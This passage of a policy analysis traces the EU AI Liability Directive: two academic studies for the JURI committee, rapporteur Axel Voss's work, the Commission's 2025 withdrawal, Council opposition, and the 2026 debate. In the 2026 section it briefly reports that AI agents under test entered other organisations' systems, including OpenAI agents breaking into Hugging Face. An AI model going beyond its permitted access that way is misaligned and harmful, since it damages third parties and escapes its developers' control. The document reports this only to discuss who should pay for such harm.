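The applicant in case B would have gained more. Nobody at the employer looked at her application, so the court could have presumed that the lack of oversight led to her rejection. The employer could have answered that a recruiter would have rejected her anyway, for instance because another candidate was clearly better. Hacker also wanted the law to state explicitly that it covers discrimination and pure economic loss. The applicant would still have had to prove how much she lost.

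If a recruiter had approved the tool's rejection of the applicant, the Commission's directive would have excluded the applicant's claim. In 2022, Hacker had asked for the presumption of a breach to apply even when a human makes the final decision.

### Bertolini's case for a single operator

In July 2025, while the Commission was considering whether to withdraw the directive, Parliament published a second study for JURI, by the law professor Andrea Bertolini. Hacker had tried to repair the directive's rules on evidence, but Bertolini thought those rules were inadequate. He ranked four options, with strict liability for high-risk systems first, a new fault-based rule for the same systems second, withdrawing the directive third, and keeping it unchanged last. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) summarised the last option as worse than no legislation.

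Bertolini objected that claimants would have had to prove a great deal to benefit from a presumption that covered only part of the causal chain. He also objected that the directive treated a breach of AI-specific duties as fault, which fits poorly with areas such as medical malpractice, where national courts examine how the individual doctor behaved. He expected judges to turn to national strict liability rules instead, so the directive would achieve little while standing in the way of a better law. These are predictions about a law that no court ever applied. The objection to the partial presumption is the most convincing, because readers can check it against the directive's text.

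Under Bertolini's own proposal, the victim would sue a single operator and would not have to work out which of five companies made the mistake. The operator would insure itself, build the cost into its prices and recover money from its suppliers where it could. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* notes that Bertolini wanted this regime because he found both the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive inadequate for high-risk AI.

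In case A, the pedestrians could have claimed compensation from the courier without proving fault or a defect, even if the courier had followed every instruction. But Bertolini also suggested that the law could replace "operator" with the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer", to keep EU law consistent. If that made both liable, the pedestrians would again face two companies that could blame each other, which would reduce the main advantage of having a single operator.

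Both professors preferred a regulation to a directive and considered product liability less strict than its name suggests, but they disagreed about what liability law can achieve. Hacker expected it to make companies more careful and to help enforce the AI Act. Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had increased spending on safety, and credited safety regulation and reputational concerns instead. He thought the purpose of liability was to compensate victims cheaply, so he considered disclosure orders and presumptions largely unnecessary under a strict regime. He also took the small number of product liability cases as a sign that the old directive had failed victims, although companies may have settled many claims out of court.

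Hacker's regulation would have covered all software and shared liability along the supply chain, while Bertolini's would have covered only high-risk AI and made one company answerable to the victim. Case B shows a problem with relying on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. Hiring tools are on it, so under Bertolini's proposal the employer would be strictly liable for the harm they cause, and legislators would have to decide whether an ordinary rejection counts as harm. If it does, every unsuccessful applicant has a claim. If only unlawful rejections count, the applicant needs the employer's records to prove discrimination.

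## Axel Voss as rapporteur and the dispute over the withdrawal

Voss was JURI's rapporteur on the 2022 proposal, and the civil liberties committee also put him in charge of its opinion. Parliament's official chronology shows that work on the file stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and resumed after the Commission sent a revised text in July 2024. That month Voss acknowledged that the new product liability rules overlapped with the directive, but he saw enough "loopholes" to carry on, Sasdelli writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, an article for the law firm Bird & Bird.

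On 21 January 2025 Voss's assistant, Kai Zenner, published a timetable on LinkedIn. Stieffatre's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* gives the main dates: a six-week consultation from 3 February, a draft report on 4 June, amendments in July and a final consultation in October. JURI would have voted in January 2026 and the full Parliament in February. MLex's *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape* called the timetable ambitious, since the file was "languishing in the Council". Even if Voss had kept to the timetable, the February vote would only have settled Parliament's position.

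Voss opened the consultation in February as planned. On 11 February, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Voss does not appear to have published a draft report or the results of the consultation, and Parliament's chronology lists neither. His and Zenner's public statements are therefore the best evidence of what he wanted.

### One law or 27

Voss made his main argument on 28 January 2025, when IMCO, Parliament's internal market committee, discussed the directive. The EU had 27 different liability laws, he said, and "perhaps we could combine them all". He did not think this would burden companies with paperwork. But he also said that if the directive created no added value for businesses, consumers or governments, "we will consider dropping it", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

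The differences between the 27 national liability laws are a problem, but the directive would have left most of them in place because it would have changed only the rules of evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an essay on the withdrawal, concludes that companies would still have needed experts in each country's liability law, and that the directive would have helped victims more than businesses.

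Voss's argument works better for a regulation that also defines who is liable and for what. Zenner moved in that direction in June 2025, when he told the law firm Simmons & Simmons that the EU needed either a directive or a regulation, with "full harmonisation". He also wanted joint liability along the supply chain, an assumption of equal shares and a ban on unfair contract terms, all of which Hacker had discussed. Zenner cited an estimate by Parliament's researchers that overhauling civil liability could add up to EUR 498.3 billion to the EU economy by 2030. That estimate is for an overhaul of the whole system, so it is weak evidence of the value of the Commission's much narrower text.

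### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's 2025 work programme gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason for withdrawing the proposal. The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said that some proposals had been stuck for years and that he seriously doubted this one would move in 2025. He also called the list of withdrawals an invitation to debate. Kroet reports in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Šefčovič said the Commission might keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it.

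On 18 February Ioana Mazilescu, an official in the Commission's justice department, told IMCO that the difficulties with the file were the main reason for the withdrawal. When JURI questioned Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that spring, she said she wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully and simplify its digital rules before proposing new ones. Kroet reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* that she also objected that each country would implement a directive differently, so the rules would not be uniform, and that she preferred regulations.

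Her last point is correct, but the Commission itself chose a directive in 2022, partly because it expected governments to resist a regulation. Her point is also an argument for replacing the proposal, which the Commission has not done.

Supporters of the directive suspected other motives. Some blamed lobbying by technology companies, and Benifei, the Italian Socialist who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, also mentioned pressure from "global allies". The announcement came around the time of a Paris summit where the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation of AI. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the directive's prospects were already poor.

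### Was the Council deadlocked?

In October 2024, months before Vance's speech, France led a group of countries that opposed the directive and questioned whether the EU needed it. They complained of conflicts with national law, overlap with product liability rules and a lack of court cases. Even governments that liked the aim found the text complicated and poorly aligned with the AI Act, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive*.

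National experts met on 11 November. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* that a large share of the countries saw no added value in the directive, and that France, Italy and Denmark were the most determined to stop it. Some asked whether to wait until the overlapping laws applied.

This opposition was strong, but the Council had not tried and failed to reach a deal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024), written for the same meeting, still asked governments for suggestions on Articles 3 and 4, the rules on disclosure and the presumption of causality. Poland, which took over the Council presidency in January 2025, wanted to continue. Parliament had no position yet, so the two institutions had nothing to negotiate.

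France, Italy and Denmark could not have blocked the directive alone. Blocking a law of this kind normally takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 30%. With one more large country they would have had enough, and many other governments were sceptical. The Commission's forecast was therefore plausible, but the Commission announced the withdrawal before Voss had written a draft that might have changed some governments' minds.

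### The objections to withdrawal

Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". He predicted "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" and said 27 legal systems would suffocate European start-ups. He also distinguished the directive from the AI Act, a difference his opponents often overlooked. The Act sets rules that companies must follow in advance, whereas the directive would have applied only once an AI system had harmed someone.

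In April 2025 Voss and Benifei wrote to Virkkunen, justice commissioner Michael McGrath and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. They warned that the withdrawal could fragment the law and weaken protection for victims, according to MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025). Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that they also asked the Commission to include an updated liability directive in the package it was planning by the end of the year to simplify digital law. The Commission did not do so, and the AI part of the package, known as the AI omnibus, instead cut back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it.

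Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green on JURI, also objected to the procedure. He told Virkkunen that he was "very puzzled" by the reasons and that the Commission needed to consult Parliament and the Council. The Commission had already announced that it intended to withdraw the text, though it left both institutions months to object before it formally did so. To object, Parliament would have had to defend a proposal on which it had not yet taken a position.

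On the substance, Lagodinsky (2025), in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, rejected the claim that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered the same ground. His examples vary in strength:

- **Damage to professional tools.** This is a real gap, because product liability does not cover property used exclusively for work.
- **Poor management by the company using the AI.** This is also a gap, since product liability is aimed at the manufacturer and its partners. The courier in case A is not liable under it for sending out a sound robot at night.
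- **Inadequate instructions.** This is a weaker example, because courts already consider instructions when they decide whether a product is defective.
- **A private person's home-made app that injures someone else.** Product liability would probably not apply, but the withdrawn directive would have helped little either, since it restricted the presumption of causality against private individuals.

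### The case for dropping it

Opposition in Parliament came from the right, the centre-right and the liberals. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, drafted IMCO's opinion. In January 2025, before the Commission's announcement, he called the directive "premature and unnecessary". He argued that new legislation would hurt businesses and that the EU should first see how the revised product liability rules worked. Jorge Martín Frías, a Spanish member of the far-right Patriots group, blamed Europe's lag in innovation on its habit of regulating. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal from the Renew group, said there was "no known case" that existing law would not cover.

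Voss also faced opposition in his own group, the centre-right EPP. Kroet (2025), in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, reports that Andreas Schwab, another German Christian Democrat, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and reconsider liability in two years. Aura Salla, a Finnish member, thought the directive flawed and unnecessary, according to Rissanen in *EU drops AI Liability Directive*. Sasdelli notes that in IMCO the EPP as a group sided with Renew and the Patriots against the proposal and wanted an assessment before any new legislation.

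Hahn's claim has some support, since the Commission's staff had found no court case in 2022. But few cases would reach court if victims could not get the evidence to bring them, or if companies settled quietly. Disputes over access to information about automated decisions were also not new. Verfassungsblog cites a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit agency's scoring formula as a trade secret. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against an automated system for detecting welfare fraud because it violated the right to private life. These cases do not refute Hahn, since neither was a claim for compensation. They do suggest that a victim's access to evidence can depend on the country and the judge.

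Waiting for the product liability rules is a reasonable way to find out how well they work for injuries, but it will not show whether victims of discrimination need help. The rules cover only new products from December 2026, so useful results are years away. Schwab's two-year pause has a similar problem because the AI omnibus has delayed some of the experience he wanted to see first.

A week after the Commission's announcement, IMCO's political coordinators decided to keep working on the directive. The committee used the time to finish an opinion against the directive, although Kroet's headline had presented the coordinators' decision as a rejection of the Commission's. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*, IMCO adopted the opinion by 32 votes to 15 on 20 May and asked JURI to propose that Parliament reject the text. So a large majority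 on one of the two main committees agreed with the Commission. JURI never voted on the directive itself.

### The vote on going to court

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have asked the Court of Justice to annul that decision. In an earlier case, *Council v Commission*, the court had accepted that the Commission may withdraw a proposal, provided it justifies doing so. A Verfassungsblog post predicted that the court would uphold this withdrawal too unless the Commission's reasons were inadequate.

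On 3 December JURI voted behind closed doors to recommend that Parliament not sue. The European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of 3 December 2025* (2025) record 20 votes in favour, two against and one abstention. Voss attended the meeting, but the minutes do not show how individual members voted on this item.

The groups had different reasons for the near-unanimous vote against challenging the withdrawal. The centre-right firmly opposed a lawsuit. Progressive members gave way because they did not want to damage another lawsuit, over a withdrawn proposal on standard-essential patents, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*. These patents cover technology that a product must use to meet a technical standard. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*, had described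 the two challenges as parallel. A weak case over the liability directive could have set a precedent that hurt the stronger patent case. The vote therefore ended the legal dispute without showing how many JURI members still wanted liability rules.

### The debate in 2026

Liability returned to the agenda in 2026 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during testing, which raised the question of who pays for harm caused before a model is on sale. In one incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen repeatedly said at an October summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

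Voss disagreed. In September he had said that the Commission was responding too slowly to advances in AI and their security risks. He also found von der Leyen's recent speech and the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act inadequate, according to Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026), a Turkish news report. These criticisms were mostly about safety and enforcement, and only partly about compensation.

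Other MEPs asked for the directive itself to be revived. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) cites written question E-10-2026-003743 as one such call. The Commission does not appear to have published a written answer by early December. Its clearest public reply came on 22 October, during Parliament's debate in Strasbourg on the global governance of AI. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and said that nobody had expected Parliament and the Council to agree soon. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

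Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. If a phone charger explodes, she said, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who had co-led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. She considered the AI Act a full rulebook already (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

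Neither comparison fits the gap very well. The revised product liability rules, due to apply less than seven weeks after the debate, already treat AI that injures someone in much the same way as van Sparrentak's charger. They do not cover harms that a charger rarely causes, such as discrimination. Kokalari's answer has a different weakness. As Benifei had pointed out in an interview a few days earlier, the AI Act's fines punish companies but do not compensate victims.

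The agent incidents fall outside both laws' provisions on compensation, and simply reviving the 2022 text would not have solved the problem. If a European company loses money because a model under test breaks into its servers, it cannot use the revised Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and applies to products on the market or in service. Companies could have used the withdrawn directive, but it gave a right to disclosure only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent does not automatically count as one. The company might have had to prove that the testing was careless without seeing any records of the test. Van Sparrentak's proposal would at least address this situation directly.

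Voss took a more international approach in the debate, proposing an inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market, a duty to report incidents and liability requirements. Liability was now one part of a much broader safety programme than the list of risky systems and compulsory insurance he had wanted in 2020.

The debate did not change the law, and by early December the Commission had not proposed a replacement. But the subject attracted attention outside the Socialists and Greens. In November the liberal group held a seminar titled *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026).
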